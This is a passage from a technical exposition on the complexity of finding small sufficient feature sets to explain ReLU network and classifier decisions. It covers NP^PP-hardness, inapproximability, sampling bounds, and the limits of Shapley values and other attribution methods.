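Fixing both copies gives exactly ½, which is not a majority. Fixing neither gives 9/16, which is a majority, but leaves u without a value. This could be a problem for the reduction, because a set that fixes neither copy in a pair does not describe an assignment.

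Wäldchen and colleagues (2021) solve this by averaging. If a set contains neither copy from some pair, its probability is the average of the probabilities after adding uᵢ and after adding vᵢ. In the example, 9/16 is the average of ¾ and ⅜. If the average is above ½, at least one of the two probabilities is too, so one of the copies can be added while keeping the probability above ½. Repeating this for every such pair gives a set with one copy from each pair, and therefore an assignment that answers the E-Maj-Sat question.

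In the 2019 version, Wäldchen and colleagues mistakenly claim at this point that adding vᵢ to such a set leaves the probability unchanged. In the example, adding v lowers it from 9/16 to 3/8, so the majority is lost. The averaging argument replaces this step, and the theorem still holds.

This proof of hardness depends on comparing probabilities exactly. With 50 choice variables, the formula for P(Φ = 1) gives only ½ + 2^(−51), even for a choice that makes F true with certainty. No realistic amount of sampling could distinguish this from ½.

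### Controlling which features to fix

So far the set may contain only the copies uᵢ and vᵢ, but it may contain any number of them. In the relevant-set problem it may contain any features, up to a limit. Let K = 2k be the number of copies. For each copy y, whose value in the input is x, we add a companion feature w with the value 1 and the condition

(y = x) OR w.

The new classifier outputs 1 only if all K conditions hold and the old classifier would output 1. The set can contain at most K features, just enough for one per condition. Fixing either y or its companion w guarantees their condition. Fixing w leaves y random, so it represents leaving y out of the set.

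A set could also ignore some conditions and fix other features, such as r or t. If the set contains neither y nor w, their condition holds with probability ¾. If it ignores three conditions in this way, all three hold with probability (¾)³ = 27/64, which is less than ½. A set that reaches a majority can therefore ignore at most two conditions, which leaves room for at most two of the other features.

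To make those two useless, the reduction replaces each of the other features with the XOR of three copies of it. The XOR of three random bits is 0 or 1 with equal probability even after any two are fixed, so fixing one or two copies changes nothing. A set can always include the missing companions in their place without lowering the probability.

The example classifier now has 13 features: u, v, their two companions, and three copies each of r₁, r₂ and t. The size limit is 2. Fixing u and the companion of v gives a probability of ¾, the same as fixing u alone gave before.

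### Moving the threshold

The remaining step is to replace "more than ½" with "at least δ". A formula with n variables is true for a whole number of its 2ⁿ assignments, so its probability of being true is a multiple of 2^(−n). Any probability above ½ is therefore at least ½ + 2^(−n). The reduction must shift the probabilities so that ½ moves below δ and ½ + 2^(−n) moves to δ or above.

If δ is greater than ½, this takes an OR with a function Π of new, independent features:

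P(Φ OR Π) = P(Φ) + (1 − P(Φ)) · P(Π).

Take a formula with three variables and δ = ¾. The function

Π = (s₁ AND s₂) OR (s₃ AND s₄ AND s₅)

is true with probability 11/32. It raises a probability of ½ to about 0.67, which is still below ¾. It raises ⅝, the next possible value, to about 0.754, which is just enough. The new probability is therefore at least ¾ exactly when the old one was more than ½. If δ is ½ or less, an AND with a suitable Π lowers the probabilities in the same way.

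For longer formulas, the range that P(Π) must fall in becomes exponentially small. Wäldchen and colleagues reach it by adding AND terms to Π one at a time, each as short as possible without overshooting the target. Each term at least halves the remaining distance, so Π needs only on the order of n² new features, all of which are 0 in the input. Changing one of them from 0 to 1 can never make Π false, so fixing them at 0 can never raise the probability, and a set gains nothing by including them.

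E-Maj-Sat is about how often a formula is true, while relevance is about how often a decision stays the same, so the two agree only if the classifier outputs 1 on the original input. Wäldchen and colleagues ensure this by joining the formula, with OR, to a long AND of new features that are all 1 in the input. The AND is true for the input but almost never for random values, and it is long enough that fixing as many of its features as the size limit allows makes no difference. Another function, built like Π, offsets the tiny probability that the AND adds.

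The two versions of the theorem differ because their proofs take the steps in a different order. The 2019 version shifts the threshold before adding the conditions. This works only if the probability 27/64 is below δ, so the 2019 version assumes that δ is at least ½. The 2021 version adds the conditions while the threshold is still ½ and shifts it afterwards, so the theorem covers every δ between 0 and 1.

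The final classifier is a Boolean circuit of polynomial size. The gate constructions turn it into a ReLU network with the same features and the same probabilities, so the problem is NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks too.

### Why the problem is no harder than NP^PP

Completeness also requires the problem to be in NP^PP. It is, because a nondeterministic program can guess the set S and then use a PP oracle to check whether S is δ-relevant.

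A PP oracle can decide whether S is δ-relevant. Suppose that Φ(x) = 1 and δ is greater than ½. (If Φ(x) = 0, we can use NOT Φ instead.) Combining Φ with a function like Π, this time using AND, lowers the threshold from "at least δ" to "more than ½". A randomised algorithm then keeps the features in S, draws the others at random, evaluates the combined function once and outputs the result. It outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when S is δ-relevant, as membership in PP requires. If δ is ½ or less, combining with OR raises the threshold instead.

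The argument requires only that the classifier be computable in polynomial time, so it applies to ReLU networks with binary inputs and rational weights as well as to circuits.

### What completeness implies

Several well-known problems in artificial intelligence are also NP^PP-complete, and Wäldchen and colleagues name three of them:

- **Probabilistic conformant planning** is the problem of finding a sequence of actions, fixed in advance, that is likely enough to reach a goal although the effects of the actions are uncertain.
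- **MAP inference** (for maximum a posteriori) is the problem of finding the most probable values of some variables in a probabilistic model, given what one has observed and averaging over the variables that remain unknown.
- **Maximum expected utility** is the problem of choosing the decisions that give the best outcome on average.

Each of these three problems requires making a choice and then averaging over everything the choice leaves open. A fast algorithm for finding smallest relevant sets would solve all three quickly, which would imply that P equals both NP and PP. A fast SAT solver would probably not be enough to produce such an algorithm, because SAT solvers search for satisfying assignments and do not count them.

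The theorem is about a yes-or-no question, but it also shows how hard it is to find the size of the smallest set. Anyone who knows that size can answer the question for every k. A program that could answer the question for any k could also be used to find the size, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For 1,000 features, that takes about ten questions.

Some networks are easy to explain despite the completeness result. The three-zeros classifier, for example, has only eight bits and can be analysed by listing all 256 inputs. The search is also manageable when k is very small. With 100 features, there are only 166,751 sets of at most three, so a program can try them all, although each check may still be hard.

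Wäldchen and colleagues describe NP^PP as "beyond the scope of conventional computing". That is fair if an algorithm has to be fast and exact on every instance, but the theorem does not show that typical instances are out of reach. *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (2025) studies abduction, the search for explanations of an observation within a logical theory. Most forms of abduction are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, like the search for a smallest sufficient reason. The paper argues that such hardness results do not make a problem hopeless and that they call for different kinds of algorithm. SAT is the usual example, since some algorithms solve formulas with short clauses much faster than by trying all assignments. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their own work and suggest looking for the properties that make a model hard to explain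 in practice.

Existing programs find the smallest sufficient reasons using SAT solvers or mixed-integer optimisation. Wäldchen and colleagues note that these programs need highly optimised solvers even for inputs with relatively few features. They also concede that applications rarely need the exact smallest set, and that a good approximation would usually be enough.

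## Why does accepting an approximate answer not help?

An explanation program can be approximate in two ways: it can estimate the probability that a set of features preserves the decision with some error, or it can return a set with more features than necessary. Allowing small errors in the probability makes it easy to check a given set, but not to find a small one. Allowing larger sets doesn't make the search easy either. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set much closer to the smallest possible size than the full set of features is. This holds even for algorithms that are allowed both kinds of approximation.

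### A tolerance for the probability

Few users care about the close cases that make an exact check hard. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a customer who wants to know why a bank rejected her loan application. She asks for a few features of her profile such that the bank would also reject 95% of applicants who share them, and she would hardly mind if the true figure were 94.9997%.

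Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduce a probability gap γ, and the program has to distinguish only two cases:

- Yes: some set of at most k features is δ-relevant.
- No: no set of at most k features is even (δ − γ)-relevant.

If neither is true, the program may answer either way. Setting γ = 0 gives back the original problem.

For the three-zeros classifier with δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the program must return yes when k = 3, because bits 3, 4 and 5 guarantee the decision. It must return no when k = 1, because the best single bit gives a probability of only 0.59. Either answer is acceptable when k = 2, because the best pair gives 0.78, which lies between δ − γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.8.

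### How many samples a check needs

To check a set S, the program draws n random completions of the input. Each one keeps the features in S and gives the others random values. The program then computes the fraction ξ of completions that leave the decision unchanged, and accepts S if ξ is at least δ − γ/2, halfway between the two thresholds.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a fraction is likely to stray from the true probability p. For every t > 0,

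P(ξ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²),

and the same bound applies to p − ξ. If S is δ-relevant, then p ≥ δ, and the program wrongly rejects S only if ξ is more than γ/2 below p. If S is not (δ − γ)-relevant, the program wrongly accepts it only if ξ is more than γ/2 above p. Putting t = γ/2 into the inequality shows that either error has a probability of at most e^(−nγ²/2). This is at most 1/3 if

n ≥ 2 ln 3/γ².

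For γ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 219.7, so 220 samples are enough. With δ = 0.8, the program accepts S if the network's decision stays the same on at least 165 of them.

Reducing the error takes relatively few extra samples. For an error of one in a million, we replace ln 3 by ln 1,000,000, which gives 2,764 samples. The number grows much faster as the gap narrows. Even with ln 3, γ = 0.01 requires 21,973 samples, and for the gap of 2^(−51) from the E-Maj-Sat reduction, the formula gives about 10³¹.

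The tolerance doesn't have to disadvantage the customer. Subercaseaux and colleagues point out that a bank may face legal trouble if it overstates how reliable an explanation is. The bank can avoid this by using the slightly higher threshold δ + γ in place of δ. A set that passes the check is then very likely to be δ-relevant, provided that the bank draws enough samples.

The sampling check is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an error of at most 1/3, so checking a set with a gap is in BPP. A nondeterministic program can guess a set of at most k features and use a BPP oracle to check it. The oracle may give either answer for a set whose probability lies inside the gap, but the result is still correct because in a no-case every set of at most k features lies below the gap. The gapped search problem is therefore in NP^BPP, whereas the exact problem is NP^PP-complete. Many complexity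 theorists suspect that BPP equals P, in which case NP^BPP is NP. The gap therefore removes the difficulty of counting but not the difficulty of searching.

The search is hard because there are too many sets to check, not because of sampling errors. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets, which no computer can go through. If one could, a union bound shows that 14,083 samples per set would be enough at γ = 0.1 for every answer to be acceptable with probability at least 2/3. Subercaseaux and colleagues make the same point with decision trees. A program can compute each probability exactly in polynomial time for a tree, but finding a smallest δ-relevant set is still hard, because there is no obvious way to search that is better than listing all sets of a given size.

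### A tolerance for the size

With both tolerances, an algorithm with approximation factor c has to return a (δ − γ)-relevant set with at most c times as many features as the smallest δ-relevant set. The returned set may therefore be both larger and less reliable than that smallest set.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves the factor d^(1−α) for all classifiers with d features. This holds for all δ and α between 0 and 1 and every gap γ with 0 ≤ γ < δ. If d is 10,000, the factor d^(1−α) is 100 for α = 0.5, about 3,981 for α = 0.1 and about 9,120 for α = 0.01, compared with the trivial factor of 10,000.

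The proof turns a formula into a classifier that has a very small relevant set if some assignment makes the formula true, and only very large ones otherwise. We can therefore use even a rough estimate of the size of the smallest relevant set to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Macdonald and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof for γ = 0.

### From a formula to a classifier

Let Φ be a CNF formula with d variables. We replace each variable xᵢ by the AND of q new features, its copies, and call this AND Uᵢ. We also add m′ + p further features v₁, v₂ and so on, which the formula does not use. The new classifier is

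Φ′ = Φ(U₁, …, U_d) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v_(m′+p)).

The input x′ we want to explain is all ones. The long AND at the end is true on this input, so the decision is 1 whether or not Φ is satisfiable.

A set of features can now represent an assignment to the variables of Φ, even though every feature has the value 1. If the set contains all q copies of xᵢ, Uᵢ is always 1. If it contains none of them, Uᵢ is almost always 0, because it is 1 only when all q random bits are 1, which has probability 2^(−q).

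We choose

q = log₂(d/(1 − δ)), rounded up, and
p = log₂(1/(δ − γ)), rounded down, plus 1.

**If Φ is satisfiable**, take a satisfying assignment and let S contain all copies of the variables it sets to 1. S has at most k′ = dq features. The variables that should be 1 are certainly 1. Each variable that should be 0 is wrongly 1 with probability 2^(−q). There are at most d of these, so by a union bound the probability of any mistake is at most d·2^(−q), which is at most 1 − δ by the choice of q. If there is no mistake, Φ is true and the output stays 1. This happens with probability at least δ, so S is a δ-relevant set with at most k′ features.

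If Φ is not satisfiable, the first part of Φ′ is 0 whatever values the copies take, so the output is 1 only if every v is 1. A set with at most m′ features leaves at least p of the m′ + p new features random. These are all 1 with probability at most 2^(−p), which is less than δ − γ by the choice of p. Every (δ − γ)-relevant set therefore has more than m′ features.

The proof puts no upper limit on m′ except that it must be polynomial in d, so we can make the difference between k′ and m′ very large.

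### How large the difference has to be

The new classifier has d′ = k′ + m′ + p features. Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm achieves the factor d′^(1−α). If Φ is satisfiable, the algorithm returns at most k′·d′^(1−α) features. If Φ is not satisfiable, it returns more than m′. The two cases cannot overlap if

m′ > k′·d′^(1−α).

Raising m′ also raises d′, but the right-hand side grows more slowly than m′ because the exponent is below 1. Wäldchen and colleagues let m′ be the larger of

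2k′(k′^(1−α) + p^(1−α)) and (2k′)^(1/α) + 1,

rounded up. This is large enough because a power between 0 and 1 of a sum is at most the sum of the powers:

k′·d′^(1−α) ≤ k′·m′^(1−α) + k′(k′^(1−α) + p^(1−α)).

Since m′ is greater than (2k′)^(1/α), the term k′·m′^(1−α) is less than m′/2. Since m′ is at least 2k′(k′^(1−α) + p^(1−α)), the rest is at most m′/2. The total is therefore less than m′.

Because α is a constant, m′ is polynomial in d, and we can write down Φ′ in polynomial time. We then run the algorithm on Φ′ and x′ and count the features it returns. If there are fewer than m′, the formula is satisfiable, and if there are more, it is not. This would decide SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP.

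The argument uses only the size of the returned set, so it also rules out algorithms that estimate the smallest size without returning a set. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* confirms that the theorem for circuits also holds for ReLU networks.

### An example with four variables

Let d = 4, δ = 0.9, γ = 0 and α = ½. Then log₂(4/0.1) is about 5.3, so q = 6 and k′ = 24. Since log₂(1/0.9) is about 0.15, p = 1. The two expressions for m′ are about 283 and exactly 2,305, so m′ = 2,305. The classifier has 24 + 2,305 + 1 = 2,330 features, and the factor to rule out is √2,330, or about 48.

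| | Φ satisfiable | Φ not satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 0.9-relevant set | at most 24 features | 2,306 features |
| What an algorithm with factor √2330 returns | at most 1,158 features | 2,306 to 2,330 features |

For example, let Φ be a formula with four clauses that requires exactly one of x₁ and x₂ to be true and exactly one of x₃ and x₄ to be true. One satisfying assignment sets x₁ and x₃ to 1 and the others to 0, so S contains the six copies of x₁ and the six copies of x₃. The copies of x₂ and x₄ are random, and the formula is true unless all six copies of x₂ or all six copies of x₄ are 1. The probability of keeping the decision is therefore (63/64)², or about 0.97. No smaller set reaches a probability of 0.9.

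If we add the six copies of x₂ to this set, x₁ and x₂ are both certainly true, which violates the formula. The probability then falls from 0.97 to practically zero. Wäldchen and colleagues write that their construction depends on the fact that adding features can make a set less relevant.

The algorithm that removes one feature at a time also does badly on this example. Suppose it tries the copies first. It can remove all 24, because the 2,306 new features guarantee the decision without them. It then can't remove any of the new features, since removing even one lowers the probability to about ½. It returns 2,306 features when 12 would have been enough. Yet a four-layer network with only 13 ReLUs, built from the gates described earlier, computes this classifier.

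A wide probability gap hardly changes the numbers. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89, the algorithm may return a set that keeps the decision only 1% of the time. The construction then needs p = 7 and has 2,336 features. If Φ is satisfiable, there is still a 0.9-relevant set with at most 24 features, but if it is not, even a 0.01-relevant set needs 2,306 features, because each new feature that stays random halves the probability.

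*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) restates the result as follows. For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish classifiers that have a (1 − ε)-relevant set of at most n^ε features from those that have no ε-relevant set of fewer than n − n^ε features, where n is the number of features. For example, with ε = ¼ and n = 10,000, it is NP-hard to distinguish classifiers where some set of at most ten features keeps the decision at least 75% of the time from those where no set of fewer than 9,990 features keeps it even 25% of the time. The paper proves the same for decision trees under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

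### Hard to search even when checking is trivial

Some explanation programs replace the features outside S with fixed baseline values, such as black pixels, instead of randomising them. A single run of the network then shows whether the decision stays the same, so no counting or sampling is needed.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* claims that the smallest set is just as hard to approximate in this setting, even within a factor of d^(1−ε), for every ε > 0. The claim is correct, but the paper doesn't prove it. Its proof uses formulas whose clauses all have the form NOT x_u OR NOT x_v, with an input of zeros and a baseline of ones. A set keeps the decision exactly if it contains at least one feature from every clause. A simple algorithm can build such a set by picking any clause with no feature in the set yet, adding both its features, and repeating until every clause has one. The picked clauses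 share no features, and the smallest set needs at least one feature from each, so the result is at most twice as large as the smallest set. Formulas of this kind therefore can't be used to prove that approximation within a factor much larger than 2 is hard.

A simpler version of Φ′ closes the gap in the proof. It uses an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, so a feature outside S is now exactly 0 and one copy of each variable is enough. If Φ is satisfiable, the variables that are 1 in a satisfying assignment form a set of at most d features that preserves the decision. If Φ is unsatisfiable, S must contain all the new features to preserve the decision, and we can add as many of those as we need.

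### What the theorem does not rule out

Wäldchen and colleagues state the theorem for deterministic algorithms, so it doesn't cover programs that sample, which are randomised. The same proof works for randomised algorithms under a different assumption, that NP is not contained in BPP, which most complexity theorists also believe. Suppose that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm returned a small enough set with probability at least 2/3 on every instance. Running it on Φ′ and counting the features would decide SAT with the same probability, so SAT would be in BPP, and so would everything else in NP.

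Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that the problem stays infeasible for "any non-trivial approximation factor", which is slightly too strong when there is a probability gap. A randomised program could check all sets of up to three features by sampling, smallest first, and return the first that passes. If none passes, it returns all d features, and the smallest δ-relevant set very probably has at least four, so the program achieves a factor of d/4. It runs in polynomial time and beats the trivial factor. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because for any fixed α, d/4 is larger than d^(1−α) once d is large enough. The program is not much use, since for 1,000 features it guarantees only a factor of 250.

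The theorem describes what happens as the number of features grows, and it is weaker for inputs of a fixed size. For classifiers with 150,000 binary features and δ = 0.9, the construction can fit a formula with 300 variables, with k′ = 3,600 and m′ = 146,399. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 40 could then decide the satisfiability of any formula of that size. For formulas with 1,000 variables, k′ rises to 14,000, and the algorithm would need a factor of 9. The proof therefore gives evidence against larger factors when the formula is smaller, but a SAT solver is also more likely to handle smaller formulas.

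The theorem does not prevent a program from certifying a set it already has. If a heat map highlights 50 pixels, 220 samples are enough to test them with a gap of 0.1, but the test does not show whether five pixels would have been enough. A program may also find small sets on many networks, or even on all the networks its users care about. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* notes that these limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods, but that many such methods scale badly anyway.

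The theorem does not rule out finding subset-minimal sets at δ = 1, and a program can still do so using a solver. A small size is harder to guarantee. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that approximating the size of the smallest sufficient reason even to within a factor of d^(½−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Subset-minimal sets are also harder to find when δ < 1. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find subset-minimal δ-relevant sets, even for decision trees.

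Insisting on δ = 1 can also make the explanation much longer. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a classifier with 1,000 binary features, one with weight 1,000 and the rest with weight 1. It outputs 1 if the weights of the features equal to 1 add up to at least 1,250. On the all-ones input, every subset-minimal sufficient reason has 251 features, but fixing the heavy feature alone preserves the decision with a probability of more than 0.999999.

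## Do Shapley values and other attribution scores avoid the problem?

Most explanation programs give every feature a score rather than searching for a small relevant set, while the hardness theorems are about sets. But when someone uses the scores to pick out the important features, the selected features form a set, and the theorems apply.

### Every relevance map is an ordering

Sorting the features by score, highest first, gives d + 1 nested sets, from the empty set S₀ to the full set S_d, where S_k contains the first k features. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) argues that the ordering is usually what matters about a relevance map, because a single score means little by itself. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) describes relevance maps as a greedy strategy for calculating the rate-distortion function.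 The strategy is greedy because each set keeps all the features in the previous set and adds one more.

The best sets of different sizes are not always nested. Take the classifier

Φ(y) = (y₁ AND y₂) OR (y₃ AND at least two of y₄, y₅, y₆, y₇)

on the input of all ones. The best single feature is y₃, which keeps the decision with probability 49/64, or about 0.77. The best pair is y₁ and y₂, which keeps it with certainty, while no pair containing y₃ does better than 0.91. An ordering that starts with y₃ is therefore not optimal for pairs, and any other ordering is not optimal for single features.

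We can turn a relevance map into a program that returns a set. The program tests S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on by sampling, and returns the first set that passes. A binary search would be quicker but unreliable, because adding features can lower the probability. With 1,000 features and a gap of γ = 0.1, 1,602 samples per set keep the chance of any wrong result below 1/3. That takes about 1.6 million runs of the network, but the number of runs grows only polynomially with the number of features.

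If the map takes polynomial time, so does the whole program, and the inapproximability theorem applies to it. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no such map can guarantee for every network that one of its d + 1 sets is δ-relevant and within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest. A program that uses a fixed cut-off instead of sampling is deterministic, so assuming P ≠ NP is enough. The theorem's proof builds a classifier from a formula. For that classifier, a good map would have to rank the copies of the variables that are true in some satisfying assignment above most other features, which would more or less reveal the assignment.

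### Anchors and sufficient explanations

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues defined an anchor in 2018 as a rule that the input satisfies, typically that certain features have certain values. The rule's precision is the probability that the decision stays the same on a random input that satisfies the rule. Its coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. The aim is to find a rule with precision at least δ and the largest possible coverage.

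If the random inputs are uniform bits, a rule that fixes the features in S has coverage 2^(−|S|). The best anchor is then a smallest δ-relevant set, and the hardness theorems apply directly. But Ribeiro and colleagues draw their random inputs from the neighbourhood of x. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their results extend to many such local distributions.

The inapproximability proof still works for one simple local distribution, in which each free feature independently keeps its value with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. The q random copies of a variable are now all 1 with probability 0.9^q instead of 2^(−q), so the construction needs more copies. The earlier example with four variables and δ = 0.9 needs 36 copies of each variable instead of 6. The number p of spare features has to grow in the same way. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and it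 works for any fixed flip probability above zero.

In 2019, Khosravi and colleagues proposed "sufficient explanations", which differ from sufficient reasons. They use a graded score and require only that the *expected* score stay on the same side of the decision threshold. Every feature in the explanation must be supporting, which for a positive decision means that randomising it alone does not raise the expected score.

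With scores of 0 and 1, uniform bits and a threshold of 0.5, this amounts to finding a smallest ½-relevant set of supporting features. Wäldchen and colleagues call the restriction to supporting features a minor difference and again conjecture that hardness carries over. It does, because when the classifier outputs 1, randomising features cannot raise the score, so every feature is supporting and the restriction has no effect. The classifier in the inapproximability proof outputs 1 on the given input, so the proof with δ = ½ covers sufficient explanations too. A ½-relevant set is a weak explanation, since the decision may change almost half the time.

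### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In the program SHAP and its relatives, the players are features. Start with an input whose features are all random, then fix the features at their values in x, one at a time and in random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the expected score when its turn comes. In symbols,

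φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and

ν(S) = E[Φ(y) | y_S = x_S] − E[Φ(y)].

In the earlier example, y₁ OR NOT y₂ on the input (1, 1), fixing y₂ changes the expected score by −1/4 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, −1/8. The Shapley value of y₁ is 3/8.

Wäldchen and colleagues show that ν is closely related to relevance. A set S is δ-relevant exactly if

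|ν(S) + E[Φ(y)] − Φ(x)| ≤ 1 − δ.

If we knew ν for every set, we would therefore know all the relevant sets. But ν has 2^d values, and the Shapley values condense them into d numbers. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that dividing up the value of coalitions is a different task from finding a small coalition with a guaranteed value.

Computing Shapley values exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. As the features go from all random to all fixed, the expected score changes by a total of Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)], whatever the order, so the Shapley values also add up to this total. If we know them all, we can work out E[Φ(y)], and multiplying it by 2^d gives the number of inputs on which the network outputs 1. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) also uses this sum to prove NP-hardness for recurrent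 ReLU networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, even when the features are independent.

Exact computation can still succeed on some networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) divides the sets S into groups according to which features they include and exclude. Within each group, it uses neural-network verification techniques to compute upper and lower bounds on the contribution of feature i. A weighted sum of these gives bounds on φᵢ, and splitting the groups further narrows the bounds until they meet. For a linear model they can meet in the first step, but in the worst case the algorithm takes exponential time.

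### What sampling guarantees

Computing the Shapley value φᵢ exactly is slow for some networks, but we can get a good estimate quickly for all of them. We draw a random input y and a random order of the features. Then we switch the features of y to their values in x in that order, and record how much the score changes when feature i switches. The expected value of this change is φᵢ, so we can repeat this n times and take the average.

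If scores lie between 0 and 1, each recorded change lies between −1 and 1. This range is twice as wide as the range for a proportion, so Hoeffding's inequality becomes

P(|average − φᵢ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−nt²/2).

For an error below t = 0.05 with 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, which requires

n ≥ 2 ln 200/0.05² ≈ 4,239.

About 4,240 samples per feature are therefore enough, however large the network is. For the estimates of 1,000 features to all be accurate at once with the same confidence, 9,765 samples per feature are enough by a union bound. One pass through a random order provides a sample for every feature, so the total is about 9.8 million runs of the network.

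This is a true worst-case guarantee, but it does not provide a relevant set. Consider an AND of m features on the all-ones input, possibly with many other features that the network ignores. The m values are equal by symmetry and add up to 1 − 2^(−m), so each is

φᵢ = (1 − 2^(−m))/m.

For m = 30 this is about 0.033. A program that reports 0 for every feature is within 0.05 of all the correct values, so it meets the guarantee. Yet all thirty features are needed for any δ above ½, because leaving even one random halves the probability of keeping the decision.

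More samples would solve this particular problem. About 38,000 per feature bring the error down to roughly 1/60, which is enough to distinguish 0.033 from 0. But even the exact Shapley values can put the features in a very bad order. Take a classifier with 1,020 features that outputs 1 if

- the first 20 features are all 1, or
- at least 600 of the other 1,000 features are 1.

A network with four ReLUs computes this function, using one for the AND, two for the count and one for the OR. On the all-ones input, the first 20 features are both a sufficient reason and the smallest 0.9-relevant set. However, when we fix the features in a random order, these 20 almost never matter. Soon after we fix a fifth of the features, the second group almost certainly contains 600 ones, and from then on the first group makes no difference. Each of the first 20 features has a Shapley value of about 0.000002,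 compared with about 0.001 for each of the others.

The exact values therefore rank all 1,000 features of the second group above the 20 that form the smallest set. If features are added in this order, it takes about 235 to reach a probability of 0.9. In larger versions of the example, the first group only has to grow with the logarithm of the second, so the ratio of this set's size to the smallest set's size grows almost in proportion to d. Unlimited computing power would not help, because even the exact values put the features in the wrong order.

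### When attribution is no better than guessing

People also use attribution scores to answer questions that don't involve small sets of features. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise her credit score, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of methods, the scores can be useless for such questions.

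The theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its average output on a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to x.

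Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near x, for example that the output rises with feature j or that it falls. The sensitivity and specificity of the user's rule are the probabilities of a correct answer under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, and always giving the same answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that with a complete and linear method the two probabilities never add up to more than 1, so no rule beats guessing.

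A pair of small networks with one feature shows how this can happen:

f(z) = z − 6.25 ϱ(z − 0.2) and g(z) = −z − 6.25 ϱ(z − 0.2).

Let x = 0 and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1. The ReLU is off near 0, so f rises and g falls there. Both functions equal 0 at x. Over the baseline, z averages 0 and ϱ(z − 0.2) averages 0.16, so both functions average −1. A complete method must therefore give the feature a score of 0 − (−1) = 1 in both cases. If we replace 6.25 by 6.25a, both scores become a, so every possible score is compatible with both hypotheses.

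The theorem needs a rich class of models because the score depends partly on how the model behaves far from x, and in a rich class the behaviour near x does not restrict the behaviour elsewhere. The proof requires the class to include functions with any given behaviour near x and a suitable piecewise linear continuation outside that neighbourhood, and the baseline must sometimes fall outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the first condition, but linear models do not, because a linear function's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere, and for them the scores are correct. Limiting the functions' steepness does not remove the obstacle.

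The theorem concerns the information in the scores, so it holds even when the scores are exact, and it does not depend on P ≠ NP. It is a worst-case result, so it may not apply when a user knows more about a model than that it is a ReLU network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in a very simple class, the functions azⁿ − z, where n is fixed and a is normally distributed. At z = 1, for suitable baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. Most results from their experiments with trained networks were also close to guessing.

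*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for extremely simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know and then evaluate the model repeatedly to find out. To test whether a watermark matters, for instance, one can change its pixels at random and see whether the output changes. If the output can change only at a limited rate, any substantial effect appears over a range of pixel values, so random changes will eventually find it. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels. Checking a given set for δ-relevance by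 sampling works the same way but needs far fewer evaluations, because it only has to estimate how *often* the decision changes, not determine whether it ever does.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient does work for questions about a small enough neighbourhood of x. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. Complexity here means the ability to fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they become informative when the trees are shallow.

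Anchors with a precision below 1 do not avoid the problem, because they give the proportion of exceptions but not their location. A deep tree can assign any labels to any finite collection of points by putting a tiny box around each, then adjust its labels elsewhere to keep the precision the same. Requiring an explanation to locate the exceptions seems too strict for some purposes. The rejected loan applicant in the earlier example would learn something from the 95% figure, even if she could not tell who the other 5% are.

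### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output, such as "with 5,000 more in income you would have got the loan". The aim is usually to find the smallest or easiest change, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks with binary inputs.

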